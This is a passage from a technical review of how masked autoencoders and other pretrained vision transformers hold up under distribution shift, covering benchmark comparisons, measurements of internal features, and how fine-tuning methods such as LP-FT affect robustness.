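On iWildCam, the methods differ by more than ten points on familiar cameras but by only three on new ones, so only part of a large clean advantage survived the shift. On Camelyon17, the gap between DINO and MSN grows from half a point on the familiar hospitals to more than five points on the new one. Clean accuracy predicts shifted accuracy poorly on Camelyon17, as Miller and colleagues had found. A line that Singh and colleagues fitted to their own models explained 96% of the variation on iWildCam but only 50% on Camelyon17.

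The effect of more pretraining data also depends on the setting. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the full network with all the labels. Under ordinary training, switching a supervised ViT-B's pretraining data from ImageNet to ImageNet-21K raised its Camelyon17 accuracy from 90.1% to 93.9%. Singh and colleagues used few labels and a frozen backbone, and the same switch lowered accuracy from 83.2% to 81.1% on Camelyon17 and by 1.7 points on iWildCam. The likely causes of this difference are the number of labels and whether the backbone was frozen, but the two studies also used different published networks for each kind of supervised pretraining, which could have contributed.

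For this reason, the MAE's first place on Camelyon17 is safest to rely on in the conditions that produced it, with around 300,000 labelled tissue patches and all weights fine-tuned. If a hospital has labelled 3,000 patches and wants to train only a small head, it faces the conditions in which frozen MAE features have done worst on ordinary photographs. On this evidence DINO is its best choice, although Singh and colleagues did not compare DINO with an MAE.

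### The missing large models

The MAE of He and colleagues outperformed its supervised counterpart on renditions and sketches only at the two larger sizes. The independent results for the MAE come from ViT-Bs, so they don't test that advantage. Goldblum and colleagues excluded large networks because few engineers can afford them, and they warn that the rankings may change with size. Across their backbones, relative performance correlated more closely with the number of parameters for ViTs (0.58) than for convolutional networks (0.35).

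For a given pretraining method, a larger model is not always better. Singh and colleagues found that the small version of DINO, with about a quarter of a ViT-B's parameters, beat the ViT-B version on Camelyon17, and that the small version of MSN beat the larger one on new camera locations. Both comparisons used frozen backbones and few labels. In that setting, a network with fewer features also gives the head fewer weights to fit.

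A large MAE would also be compared with better supervised models today than it was in 2021. Dünkel and colleagues tested DeiT3 at five sizes. Its relative corruption error fell from 0.747 for the smallest network to 0.610 at ViT-B and 0.574 at ViT-L, and stayed about the same at ViT-H (0.582). The supervised networks in the original MAE comparison barely improved with size, which accounted for much of the large MAE's lead.

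## What measurements inside the trained networks show

Accuracy figures don't explain why one classifier does better than another, so several groups have measured how much the features inside the trained networks change when an image loses detail and what kind of detail those features depend on. These measurements might explain why a ViT-B MAE matches contrastive networks on renditions and sketches but is less accurate on corrupted images.

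### Blur and hidden patches

Anika Shrivastava and two colleagues looked inside a fine-tuned ViT-B MAE in *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders*, published in February 2026. They first blurred the test images at ten strengths, replacing each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels in a window around it. Accuracy fell from 89.8% at the mildest setting to 80.8% at the strongest. Even the strongest blur used a window only 11 pixels wide, narrower than a 16-pixel ViT-B patch. It removes fine texture but leaves the outline of most objects.

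They then hid the patches that mattered most to the network, which they identified with attention rollout. This method multiplies together the tables of attention weights from successive blocks to estimate how much each patch contributes to the output. Accuracy stayed high with the top half of the patches hidden and dropped sharply when more than 60% were hidden. With 90% hidden, which leaves about 20 of the 196 patches, accuracy was still 60.8%.

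The blur and occlusion tests used 50 images from each of ten ImageNet classes, including several dog breeds and easy classes such as balloon and mosque. With 500 images, chance can move an accuracy near 85% by about three points either way. Shrivastava and colleagues also did not run the same tests on a supervised or contrastive network. A vision transformer trained only on labels might have done as well, so the results do not show that reconstruction pretraining caused this classifier's stability.

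They explain the stability by the direction of the features. For each image they averaged the patch vectors in the last block, once for the clean image and once for the damaged one, and computed the cosine of the angle between the two averages:

cos θ = (z_clean · z_damaged) / (|z_clean| · |z_damaged|).

A value of 1 means the direction is unchanged. The average was 0.97 at the mildest blur, 0.79 at the strongest, and 0.67 with 90% of the patches hidden. At the strongest blur, images the network still classified correctly averaged about 0.92, and misclassified images averaged about 0.29.

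That gap is nearly guaranteed by the network's design, because the classification head computes its class scores from this same averaged vector. A vector that turns far enough will usually get a different label. The cosine shows where the error becomes visible, but why the vector turns for some images and not others remains an open question.

Shrivastava and colleagues also report that classes separate in the MAE's features before any labelled training. In plots of 100 images from the ten classes, clusters appeared from about the ninth of the 12 blocks. The separation was weaker with more classes. In *Contrastive Tuning*, Lehner, Alkin and colleagues (2023) grouped an MAE's features automatically and compared the groups with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The match was 11.1%, because the groups followed broad categories such as food, animals and vehicles. In their nearest-neighbour test, a ViT-B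 reached 51.1% when pretrained as an MAE and 72.6% when pretrained with MoCo v3.

### Masking as training for occlusion

Kong and Zhang (2022), in *Understanding Masked Image Modeling via Learning Occlusion Invariant Feature*, supply the comparison with other networks that the occlusion test lacks. They are one source of the view that masked autoencoders are a special case of contrastive learning. Let f be the encoder and d the decoder. The MAE's loss is

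| d(f(visible patches)) − hidden pixels |².

Suppose that the encoder keeps enough information for some second decoder d′ to restore the hidden patches from their own features. Then d′(f(hidden patches)) can stand in for the hidden pixels, and the loss becomes

| d(f(visible patches)) − d′(f(hidden patches)) |².

The loss compares two views of one image that contain different patches, so lowering it should make the features insensitive to which patches are visible.

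Kong and Zhang compared features of whole images with features of the same images after removing 10% to 90% of the patches. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between images in one set of features with those in the other. A value of 1 means that both sets have the same pattern of similarities. The MAE's CKA stayed high at every block. The supervised network and MoCo v3 scored much lower, especially with many patches removed. Fine-tuning lowered the MAE's values, but they remained above those of a network that started from random weights.

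Two further experiments suggest that the masking matters more than the pixel loss. In the first, Kong and Zhang kept the masking but replaced the pixel comparison with the usual contrastive loss. After 400 passes of pretraining and full fine-tuning, clean accuracy was 83.1%, against 83.2% for their own MAE. They had to add colour changes because two sets of patches from one photograph share its colours, so the network could match them on colour alone. In the second, they pretrained on very few images, in one case a single image, and then fine-tuned on all of ImageNet. The result still beat training from random weights by a clear margin. They infer that the encoder learns to handle missing patches largely regardless of what the pictures show.

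This invariance is narrow. In *Objectives Matter*, Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues (2023) trained an image generator to redraw a picture from a backbone's feature vector alone. Whatever stays the same across many redrawings must be stored in the vector. Redrawings from DINO and MoCo v3 features showed the object facing either way, whereas those from MAE features kept its original direction.

### Local or global attention

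In every block of a vision transformer, each patch updates its vector with a weighted average of information from all patches. Each block does this several times in parallel, and each parallel copy is an attention head, which has nothing to do with the classification head. The attention distance of one such copy is

D = average over patches i of Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · dᵢⱼ,

where aᵢⱼ is the weight that patch i gives to patch j and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them. If a patch gives half its weight to itself and half to a patch 64 pixels away, its contribution is 32 pixels.

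Shrivastava and colleagues found attention distances of about 80 to 120 pixels in all heads and blocks of the MAE. They conclude that the MAE gathers information globally from the first block, because a network that sees only a quarter of the patches cannot rely on neighbours. Xie, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling*, had reported nearly the opposite for SimMIM. Its heads mixed short and long ranges in every block, and the average distance shrank slightly with depth, while supervised and MoCo v3 networks attended locally in the lower blocks and globally in the higher ones.

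The difference between the two methods may explain part of this. SimMIM feeds placeholder vectors for the hidden patches into the backbone and has only a single linear layer as its decoder, so the backbone's last blocks have to do the decoding. An MAE has a separate decoder for this.

But the conflict persists when both measurements concern an MAE. *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) computed attention distances on 5,000 images for six ViT-Bs: an MAE, a BEiT, DINO, MoCo v3, CLIP and a supervised network. All six had many global attention heads in the first blocks and a dip in attention distance around blocks 3 to 6. After that, the distances rose again in the four networks trained with labels, captions or matched views. They stayed lower in the MAE and BEiT, so attention in the later blocks was more local in those two.

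The 2026 figures are also hard to believe. Attention spread evenly over all 196 patches would give an average distance of about 116 pixels. A range of 80 to 120 pixels would mean that no attention head in the MAE concentrates on its surroundings, yet Walmer and colleagues found heads in every network they studied that attend almost only to an adjacent patch. One possible cause is that the method of He and colleagues shuffles the patches before discarding some. If the analysis overlooked the shuffle, it would have measured distances between the wrong positions. The paper gives too little detail about the calculation to check this guess. Its comparison with "standard" vision transformers also relies on a plot adapted from an older paper, not a new measurement.

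Attention distance helps explain one result on clean images. In *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2023) restricted MoCo v3's attention to a neighbourhood around each patch. Accuracy fell under a linear probe and rose after fine-tuning, and both changes brought the network's results closer to MAE's. These distances do not establish whether local attention makes a classifier more or less robust. Xie and colleagues also found that, after fine-tuning, a SwinV2-B pretrained with masking had attention distances very similar to those of a supervised one.

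### Texture, shape and frequency

Park and colleagues also asked which image content the two kinds of pretraining favour. They treated the 14 by 14 grid of patch vectors as a small image and used a Fourier transform to separate slow changes across it from rapid ones. The highest frequencies, relative to the lowest, were stronger in SimMIM's features than in MoCo v3's.

This measurement alone is weak evidence about texture. The fastest change on such a grid is from one patch to the next, so a high value means that neighbouring patches have different features, not that the network uses the fine detail within a patch. Two other tests give more direct evidence. One used Stylized ImageNet, whose pictures keep their outlines but take on the texture of something else. The other added random noise in one frequency band at a time and measured the loss of accuracy.

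With linear probes, MoCo v3 relied more on shape than a supervised network did, and SimMIM relied more on texture. SimMIM also lost much more accuracy than MoCo v3 under fine-grained noise. When Park and colleagues repeated both tests after full fine-tuning, the differences were in the same direction but considerably smaller.

They ran the texture and noise tests on SimMIM and showed only that the MAE and BEiT have similar attention. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested a fine-tuned ViT-B MAE. They removed the high frequencies from ImageNet validation images, which amounts to a controlled blur, and the MAE did worse than the supervised network and the other masked networks. This is compatible with the 2026 study, which found the MAE stable under blur but did not compare it with other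 networks.

The variance objection implies that slow changes across an image fill an autoencoder's capacity, whereas Shi and colleagues suspected that fine detail does. In these results, masked networks do depend more on fine detail than other networks of the same size. The MAE's usual target may contribute, since normalising each patch removes its overall brightness and contrast. It cannot be the whole cause, because SimMIM predicts unnormalised pixels and shows the same tendency.

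### The target and small adversarial changes

Huang and colleagues also compared five fine-tuned ViT-Bs under several standard adversarial attacks, which search for tiny pixel changes that make a classifier mislabel an image. Under one of the weakest attacks, the MAE classified 14.3% of the altered images correctly. BEiT reached 25.0% and the supervised network 26.2%, although both were less accurate than the MAE on unaltered images. MoCo v3 and PeCo, a method similar to BEiT whose codes carry more information about objects, both exceeded 31%.

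BEiT and PeCo also hide patches, but they predict codes instead of pixels. Huang and colleagues therefore hypothesise that predicting pixels makes the MAE more vulnerable to adversarial attack. To predict pixels, a network has to store local texture and even noise, and adversarial changes to natural images consist mostly of medium and high frequencies. Other causes are possible, because the methods also mask images differently, and Huang and colleagues note that the MAE's fine-tuning recipe often takes larger steps in the pretrained blocks. The attack also disturbed the MAE's features most in its last three blocks, which the researchers suspect change most during fine-tuning.

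Changing the target within one method is better evidence. Huang and colleagues pretrained an MAE with a second loss that compares the reconstruction with the original in the features of a small pretrained transformer. Under an attack twice as strong as the earlier one, accuracy rose from 1.9% to 9.3%, about the level of the supervised network (8.8%), and clean accuracy rose slightly. Some of the gain may come from what the small transformer had learned rather than from the less literal target. Keeping the pixel target but pretraining on adversarially altered patches helped almost as much (8.4%).

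### Do the measurements predict the test results?

Networks that depend on fine detail should lose accuracy when noise covers it or blur removes it. Consistent with this, the fine-tuned MAE had a worse mCE than DINO and MoCo v3, and Shrivastava and colleagues found that noise lowered the MAE's accuracy on ImageNet-C more steeply than blur or weather did. However, mCE averages 15 corruptions, and noise may be the hardest kind for other networks too. A stricter test would fine-tune all the networks alike and compare them on each type of corruption.

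The fine-tuned MAE did about as well as DINO and MoCo v3 on sketches and renditions, and about as well as a supervised ViT-B on restyled photographs. This contradicts the prediction that a classifier that relies on texture should do badly on drawings, which have little of it. Fine-tuning with labels is probably the reason. Besides the smaller texture gap that Park and colleagues measured, Shekhar and colleagues found that fine-tuning moves an MAE's class information into its last block and makes its features more like those of pretrained contrastive networks.

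The standard benchmarks barely test invariance to occlusion, which is the invariance that masking most clearly produces. Among the ImageNet-C corruptions, only snow and frost cover parts of the image, and sketches usually show the whole object.

Most of these links between a measured quantity and robustness are correlations across a few published networks, which differ in more than their training objective. The image alterations in MoCo v3's pretraining are another possible explanation, and Huang and colleagues attribute its better adversarial accuracy to them. Pretraining MoCo v3 without blur, or an MAE with it, would help separate the two explanations.

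Park and colleagues varied the objective directly by training one network on a weighted sum of the two losses, 0.2 for MoCo's and 0.8 for SimMIM's. Its early blocks amplified high frequencies, as SimMIM's do, and its late blocks reduced them. It was more accurate than networks trained on either loss alone, both on clean ImageNet and on iNaturalist, a large collection of species photographs, where it reached 68.8% against 62.1% for SimMIM and 66.2% for MoCo. The objective therefore shapes the frequency profile, but they compared these mixtures on unshifted data, so the results don't show whether a better profile makes a classifier more robust.

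## What fine-tuning does to a pretrained model's robustness

Full fine-tuning reduces many differences between pretrained networks, including the stronger reliance on texture that masked pretraining produces, and it may also reduce differences in robustness. Most of the evidence comes from networks pretrained with labels, captions or contrastive objectives, and some of it does not apply to an MAE.

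### Effective robustness from epoch to epoch

After each pass through the labelled images, Andreassen and colleagues measured effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy lies above the line that ordinary models follow. Most of their networks were BiT models, which are ResNets pretrained on ImageNet, ImageNet-21K or the much larger JFT collection. They trained these networks on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10.1, a new test set that other researchers collected in the same way as the original.

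During fine-tuning, effective robustness rose to a peak and then declined. On ImageNet-V2 it had disappeared by the time training converged. Networks trained from random weights never had any. On ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, a large network pretrained on JFT kept some effective robustness to the end of training, and the researchers do not know why the results on these two test sets differ from those on ImageNet-V2.

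The decline does not mean that the classifiers got worse on shifted images. Clean and shifted accuracy both kept rising. The line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted for ImageNet-V2 is

logit(shifted accuracy) = 0.9225 · logit(clean accuracy) − 0.4896.

Suppose a network's effective robustness peaks halfway through training, when it has 70% clean accuracy and 60% shifted accuracy. The line predicts 57.2% shifted accuracy, so its effective robustness is 2.8 points. At the end of training, it has 85% clean accuracy and 75.2% shifted accuracy. This is exactly what the line predicts, so its effective robustness is zero, but its shifted accuracy is 15.2 points higher than at the peak. Stopping at the peak would have produced a classifier that was less accurate on both clean and shifted images.

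The researchers trained only the head of the pretrained BiT models, leaving the backbone unchanged. Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 still disappeared, so damage to the pretrained features cannot be the cause. Similarly, CLIP has high effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 when its classifier comes from text descriptions of the classes, but none under a linear probe. A head trained for long enough on ImageNet's labels probably learns to rely on whichever features work best for ImageNet's photographs, much as a network trained from scratch does. Shi and colleagues' shortcut experiments show an extreme case, in which ordinary heads fell to chance even though the features still contained the information needed to classify the images correctly.

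Larger networks and larger, more varied pretraining sets gave higher peaks. Pretraining on larger random subsets of JFT raised the peak until the subsets reached about 32 million images, after which it levelled off. Adding a round of training on ImageNet between pretraining on ImageNet-21K and the final training on CIFAR-10 lowered the peak by about a point.

Every standard network in the comparison misclassified the same 4.8% of ImageNet's validation images. At its peak, the best BiT network classified 237 of these correctly, about a tenth, spread over 198 classes.

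Attempts to keep the peak in effective robustness failed. In one, a ResNet-18 continued to see ImageNet images while it learned CIFAR-10. It kept 63% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 39% without those images, but it kept no additional effective robustness. Forgetting the pretraining task therefore does not explain the decline either. Training on only the hardest images raised effective robustness but lowered clean accuracy.

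Nearly all these networks learned from class labels, so the experiment does not establish whether the same holds for pretraining by reconstruction. The fitted line can still be applied to MAE classifiers at the end of fine-tuning. For the fine-tuned MAE ViT-B of Goldblum and colleagues, which has 83.4% clean accuracy, the line predicts 73.1% on ImageNet-V2, and the network scored 73.5%. The ViT-B and ViT-L MAEs in Ren and colleagues' comparison are 0.5 points below the line and 0.1 points above it, respectively. These MAEs, like the BiT models, therefore finished fine-tuning with almost no effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. The figures do not show whether they were above the line earlier in fine-tuning.

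### How a random head distorts good features

Fine-tuning can also harm the backbone. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, trace the harm to the head, which engineers normally add with random weights and train together with the pretrained backbone. Each update to the backbone depends on the head's current weights, so the backbone starts by adapting to a head that has not yet been trained. The updates also change only how the backbone responds to the kinds of input that occur in the labelled images.

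In an invented example, a backbone reduces each image to one number, b · fur + c · outline, and the head multiplies this number by v. The correct score is fur + outline, and pretraining has already set b = c = 1, so the features are perfect and the ideal head is v = 1. The labelled photographs differ only in fur, and their outline value is always 0. The shifted images are sketches, which have an outline and no fur.

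For a photograph with fur = 1, the loss is (v · b − 1)². Gradient descent with very small steps changes v in proportion to b, and b in proportion to v, which keeps b² − v² constant. The weight c never changes, because outline is 0 in every labelled image. If the head starts at v = 0, b² − v² stays at 1 and training stops when v · b = 1, so b ≈ 1.27 and v ≈ 0.79.

| Labelled training | b | c | v | Score for a photograph (correct: 1) | Score for a sketch (correct: 1) |
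|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning from v = 0 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuning from v = 2 | 0.55 | 1 | 1.82 | 1 | 1.82 |
| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Fine-tuning fits the photographs perfectly in every case, but it changes the fur weight without changing the outline weight, which leaves the head with the wrong size for sketches. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. If the head starts from the linear probe's solution, the loss is already zero, so fine-tuning leaves the weights unchanged. Their remedy, LP-FT, fits a linear probe first and then fine-tunes the whole network from there.

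The paper proves a general version for a two-layer linear network whose backbone outputs k numbers. At every moment of fine-tuning,

√(shifted error) ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε ].

- σ measures how much the shifted inputs vary in the direction where they vary least.
- cos θ is the overlap between the directions that the backbone responds to and the directions missing from the labelled data.
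- φ is the mismatch between the starting head and the ideal head.
- ‖w‖ is the size of the ideal classifier's weights.
- ε is the error in the pretrained features.

The bound holds throughout training, so stopping early cannot remove the problem. With perfect features (ε = 0), a linear probe has no error on shifted data, while fine-tuning from a random head always has some.

Because of the −ε term, the right-hand side is negative once the features are poor enough, and the bound then rules nothing out. Kumar and colleagues prove that probing beats fine-tuning on shifted data only as the features approach the ideal ones. They also prove that fine-tuning has lower clean error when the features are imperfect, because it can correct them and a probe cannot.

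### Probing against fine-tuning on real shifts

Kumar and colleagues tested the theory on ten shifts. They used a CLIP ViT-B for ImageNet and ResNet-50s pretrained with CLIP or versions of MoCo for the other datasets. They chose training settings by clean accuracy and used the shifted images only for testing. The table gives accuracy on the shifted images. The LP-FT figure for the four ImageNet sets is calculated from the published averages.

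| Shift | Fine-tuning | Linear probe | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 (a near copy) | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 to STL (another photo collection) | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| Living-17 (new subtypes of the same animals) | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| Entity-30 (new subtypes of 30 broad classes) | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| DomainNet, sketches to other styles | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| FMoW, North America to Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
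| ImageNet to V2, R, A and Sketch (average) | 48.1 | 58.1 | 60.6 |
| Average of all ten | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |

On clean images, fine-tuning averaged 85.1%, the probe 82.9% and LP-FT 85.7%. The probe scored lower than fine-tuning on only two shifted sets, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, which closely resemble the original data.

Measurements of the features partly confirm the proposed mechanism. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of clean images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. Clean images' features moved more, as the theory requires, but only by about a tenth. With LP-FT, the distances were 0.0011 and 0.0009. When the researchers chose each method's step size and stopping point using the shifted test images, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy and the probe 67.1%, which is consistent with the theorem about early stopping.

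Some of the loss of robustness on ImageNet probably comes from the particular fine-tuning recipe. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness After Fine-Tuning* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) lists results after full fine-tuning on ImageNet for a ViT-B that OpenAI pretrained on 400 million captioned images, apparently the same CLIP network.

| CLIP ViT-B | Clean | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
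|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, Kumar and colleagues | 79.7 | 69.7 | 45.7 | 70.6 | 46.4 |
| Fine-tuned, Kumar and colleagues | 81.7 | 71.5 | 27.8 | 52.4 | 40.5 |
| Fine-tuned, listed by Hwang and colleagues | 85.3 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 65.9 | 50.9 |

The stronger recipe raised accuracy by 13.5 points on ImageNet-R and 19.5 on ImageNet-A. With this recipe, fine-tuning beats the linear probe on every set except ImageNet-R. Kumar and colleagues tried only three step sizes on ImageNet because of the compute required, so their experiment may overstate how much robustness a model must lose in fine-tuning.

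Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, found the opposite order. They trained a ViT-B on one of DomainNet's six styles, tested it on the others, and repeated this for every style with seven adaptation methods. Linear probing scored lowest on the other styles, at 61%, and full fine-tuning scored highest, at 73%. The five lightweight methods, which train a small number of added or selected weights, came close to full fine-tuning.

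Several conditions differ between the two studies:

- **The backbone.** Li and colleagues used a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K's labels, whereas Kumar and colleagues used CLIP and contrastive networks. Kumar and colleagues themselves found that fine-tuning could beat the probe when they replaced MoCo-v2 with the older, weaker MoCo-v1.
- **The number of labelled images.** Kumar and colleagues trained on about 20,000 images from a reduced DomainNet. Their fine-tuned network was worse than the probe even on clean images there (84.5% against 89.4%), so it may simply have had too few labels. Li and colleagues used the full collection, which averages almost 100,000 images per style.
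- **The stopping point.** Li and colleagues report the highest shifted score during training, which an engineer without shifted labels could not identify. Kumar and colleagues stopped according to clean accuracy.

The 73% also looks too high for ordinary accuracy on DomainNet. Liu and colleagues trained a ViT-B with the same kind of pretraining on five styles at once and reached only 47.1% on the sixth. Also, networks that Li and colleagues trained on quick line drawings scored higher on the other styles (72%) than networks trained on photographs (64%). The ranking of the methods is more credible than the accuracy figures, and fits the idea that fine-tuning helps when labels are plentiful and a linear head cannot use the features well.

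Li and colleagues also tracked accuracy within each training run. Accuracy on shifted images rose with clean accuracy and then levelled off. By contrast, on Caltech-256, a set of object photographs, accuracy under adversarial attack peaked at about 25% near step 400 and fell to about 10% by the end, while clean accuracy reached about 90%. Longer fine-tuning can therefore make a classifier easier to fool with tiny pixel changes without much reducing its accuracy on images in new styles.

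### The masked autoencoder's weaker starting point

Probing can beat fine-tuning only if the probe is a good classifier, and an MAE's probe is weak. In He and colleagues' experiments, the MAE ViT-L had 73.5% clean accuracy with a linear probe and 84.9% after full fine-tuning, a gap of 11.4 points. The gap was two points for Kumar and colleagues' CLIP network. Training one of the ViT-L's 24 blocks closed two-thirds of the MAE's gap.

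The gap in clean accuracy between probed and fine-tuned MAEs makes it hard to support a claim that fine-tuning erases an MAE's robustness. The ImageNet-V2 line of Andreassen and colleagues predicts 61.1% accuracy for a probed MAE with 73.5% clean accuracy and 75.1% for a fine-tuned one with 84.9%. The probed MAE would need about 14 points of effective robustness to match the accuracy predicted for the fine-tuned one. None of the 55 pretrained networks that Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested had more than 1.8 points.

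Comparing published results from two separate studies gives a rough check on other shifts. Kong and colleagues tested an MAE ViT-B with a linear probe, and Goldblum and colleagues tested one after full fine-tuning.

| MAE ViT-B | Clean | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 67.4 | 54.2 | 25.2 | 15.5 |
| Fully fine-tuned | 83.4 | 73.5 | 48.8 | 34.8 |
| Gain | 16.0 | 19.3 | 23.6 | 19.3 |

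The fine-tuned MAE does far better than the probed MAE on every set, but CLIP lost 18 points on renditions when Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned it. The probed MAE already lay almost exactly on the ImageNet-V2 line, so it had no effective robustness there for fine-tuning to remove.

Whether fine-tuning changed the MAE's effective robustness on renditions and sketches depends on how fast shifted accuracy normally rises with clean accuracy. Starting from the probe's scores, a logit slope of 1 predicts 45.0% on ImageNet-R and 30.8% on ImageNet-Sketch at 83.4% clean accuracy. The steeper slopes of about 1.3 and 1.4, estimated earlier from three convolutional networks, predict 51.7% and 38.9%. The fine-tuned MAE scored between the two predictions on both sets, so fine-tuning seems to have moved it roughly along the usual trend, with no clear loss or gain in effective robustness. The comparison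 is crude because the two studies used different networks and fine-tuning included strong image alterations.

The theory of Kumar and colleagues is consistent with this. Their proof that a linear probe beats fine-tuning under distribution shift requires features from which a linear head can nearly reproduce the ideal classifier, and an MAE's features are far from that. LP-FT might still help an MAE, since the probe's head is a better starting point than a random one. But for a ViT-B, that head misclassifies about a third of ImageNet's validation images, so the backbone would still have to change a good deal.

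Results at the endpoints cannot rule out a peak in robustness between them. A direct test would be to save an MAE classifier after every epoch of fine-tuning and plot its accuracy on shifted data against its clean accuracy, as Andreassen and colleagues did for BiT. Repeating this with one, two, four and all blocks trained would show whether the large early gains in clean accuracy come with extra robustness that later training removes. Partial fine-tuning is the most promising place to look because it gives the MAE most of its accuracy while leaving most pretrained weights unchanged. He and colleagues measured only clean accuracy in their partial fine-tuning experiments.

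### Unfamiliar inputs and biased labels

How much robustness a model can keep after fine-tuning also depends on the kind of shift. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' rule of thumb is that pretraining helps with unfamiliar inputs but not with biased labelled data. This would explain why the BiT network kept some effective robustness on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet but none on ImageNet-V2, whose images look like ImageNet's.

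They tested the rule on natural shifts by splitting each shifted set in two. They trained a classifier to tell ImageNet images from images in the shifted set. Shifted images that it could easily mistake for ImageNet images went into a familiar part, and the rest into an unfamiliar part. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, the 55 pretrained networks had substantially higher effective robustness on the unfamiliar part. On ImageNet-V2, the networks had very little on either part. The researchers could not split ObjectNet, because the classifier could easily mistake fewer than 50 of its images for ImageNet images.

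Their artificial shifts support the same conclusion. Besides adding coloured tints, the team changed how common each class was, which introduces nothing new, and turned the test images upside down, which introduces something unseen in training. Pretrained networks had substantial effective robustness on the upside-down images but almost none when only the class frequencies changed. The team tested ordinary fine-tuning, LP-FT and fine-tuning from a classifier built on text descriptions, so starting from a better head did not correct the bias in the training set.

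On FMoW, researchers fine-tuned a CLIP ResNet-50 and then retrained its last layer on images balanced across regions of the world. Pretraining and rebalancing each raised effective robustness in the worst-performing region, and combining them raised it further. The two steps corrected predictions on largely different images, which suggests that they address different causes of error.

A second experiment used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, with the task of recognising blond hair. In the data, 24% of the women and only 2% of the men are blond, so a classifier can use gender as a shortcut. A CLIP ViT-B fine-tuned on the whole set had very little effective robustness on the group it classified least accurately. The team then built a set of 64 images: 32 photographs of women, and a copy of each with the hair colour edited to the opposite class, so that hair colour was the main difference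 between the classes. Fine-tuning the same network on these images gave both high accuracy and high effective robustness, and the resulting classifier worked on men although the set contained none. Networks that started from random weights needed many more edited images to reach similar accuracy.

The 64-image remedy may work less well for an MAE than for CLIP, because a small unbiased set is useful only if the backbone can learn from few examples. With 1% of ImageNet's labels, the MAE trailed CLIP by about ten points.

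### Further training on a shifted set

Engineers sometimes continue to train a finished ImageNet classifier on a narrower collection, such as sketches. *ImageNet-RIB*, the benchmark that Hwang and colleagues built, measures what this does to accuracy on other shifts. It uses eight shifted versions of ImageNet. A program trains the classifier on one of them, measures the change in accuracy on the other seven, and repeats this for each of the eight. The score is the average change, in points:

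change for set i = average over the other sets j of (accuracy on j after training on i − accuracy on j before).

The table gives results for ViT-Bs. All of them had already been trained on ImageNet's labels, whatever dataset they were first pretrained on. The average accuracies are calculated from the published figures.

| First pretraining | Average before | Change, fine-tuning | Average after fine-tuning | Change, linear probe | Change, LP-FT |
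|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, labels | 41.8 | +1.3 | 43.1 | +0.7 | +2.3 |
| ImageNet-21K, labels | 56.6 | −5.5 | 51.1 | −0.3 | −2.6 |
| OpenAI, 400 million captioned images | 60.6 | −38.0 | 22.6 | −2.0 | −36.9 |
| LAION, two billion captioned images | 60.4 | −38.1 | 22.3 | −2.0 | −37.1 |

The networks with the most pretraining data were the most robust before fine-tuning and by far the least robust after it. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the strongest pretrained network is not always the best starting point for a small specialised dataset. Robustness also collapsed after pretraining on 400 million images from LAION, but not after pretraining on 100 million.

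A random head cannot explain these losses, because the classifiers kept the heads they had learned on ImageNet, and LP-FT, which fixes the random-head problem, recovered only about a point. The training settings are a more likely cause. Every backbone was trained for ten passes with the same step size, but Goldblum and colleagues had found that the best step size on ImageNet was ten times smaller for CLIP than for the MAE. Hwang and colleagues also ran a version that picked the best model on held-out images, but a single step size can still be far too large for one backbone and suitable for another.

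The benchmark's main results include no network pretrained by reconstruction. An MAE pretrained on ImageNet was trained on the same images as the network in the table's top row, and its best step size on ImageNet was relatively large, so a collapse like CLIP's seems unlikely. It also has less robustness to lose, since the MAE ViT-B scored 48.8% on renditions after fine-tuning on ImageNet, compared with 68.8% for the LAION network before its extra training.

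## Methods that try to keep or add robustness

Several groups have changed one step in building a classifier to see whether it does better on shifted images. These experiments also help show where robustness is lost. If changing how the model is trained on labelled images restores robustness, then pretraining had supplied it and the labelled training had removed it. Most of the experiments use CLIP, which starts out far more robust than a masked autoencoder, so their results may not apply to masked autoencoders.

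### Averaging the weights before and after fine-tuning

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of a network before and after fine-tuning. It needs a zero-shot classifier, meaning a network that can assign labels before it has trained on the task. CLIP qualifies because it also has a text encoder. A program turns each class name into a caption such as "a photo of a lemon" and picks the class whose caption best matches the image. The engineer fine-tunes a copy of this classifier on labelled images and then combines the two versions, weight by weight:

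final weight = (1 − α) · weight before fine-tuning + α · weight after fine-tuning.

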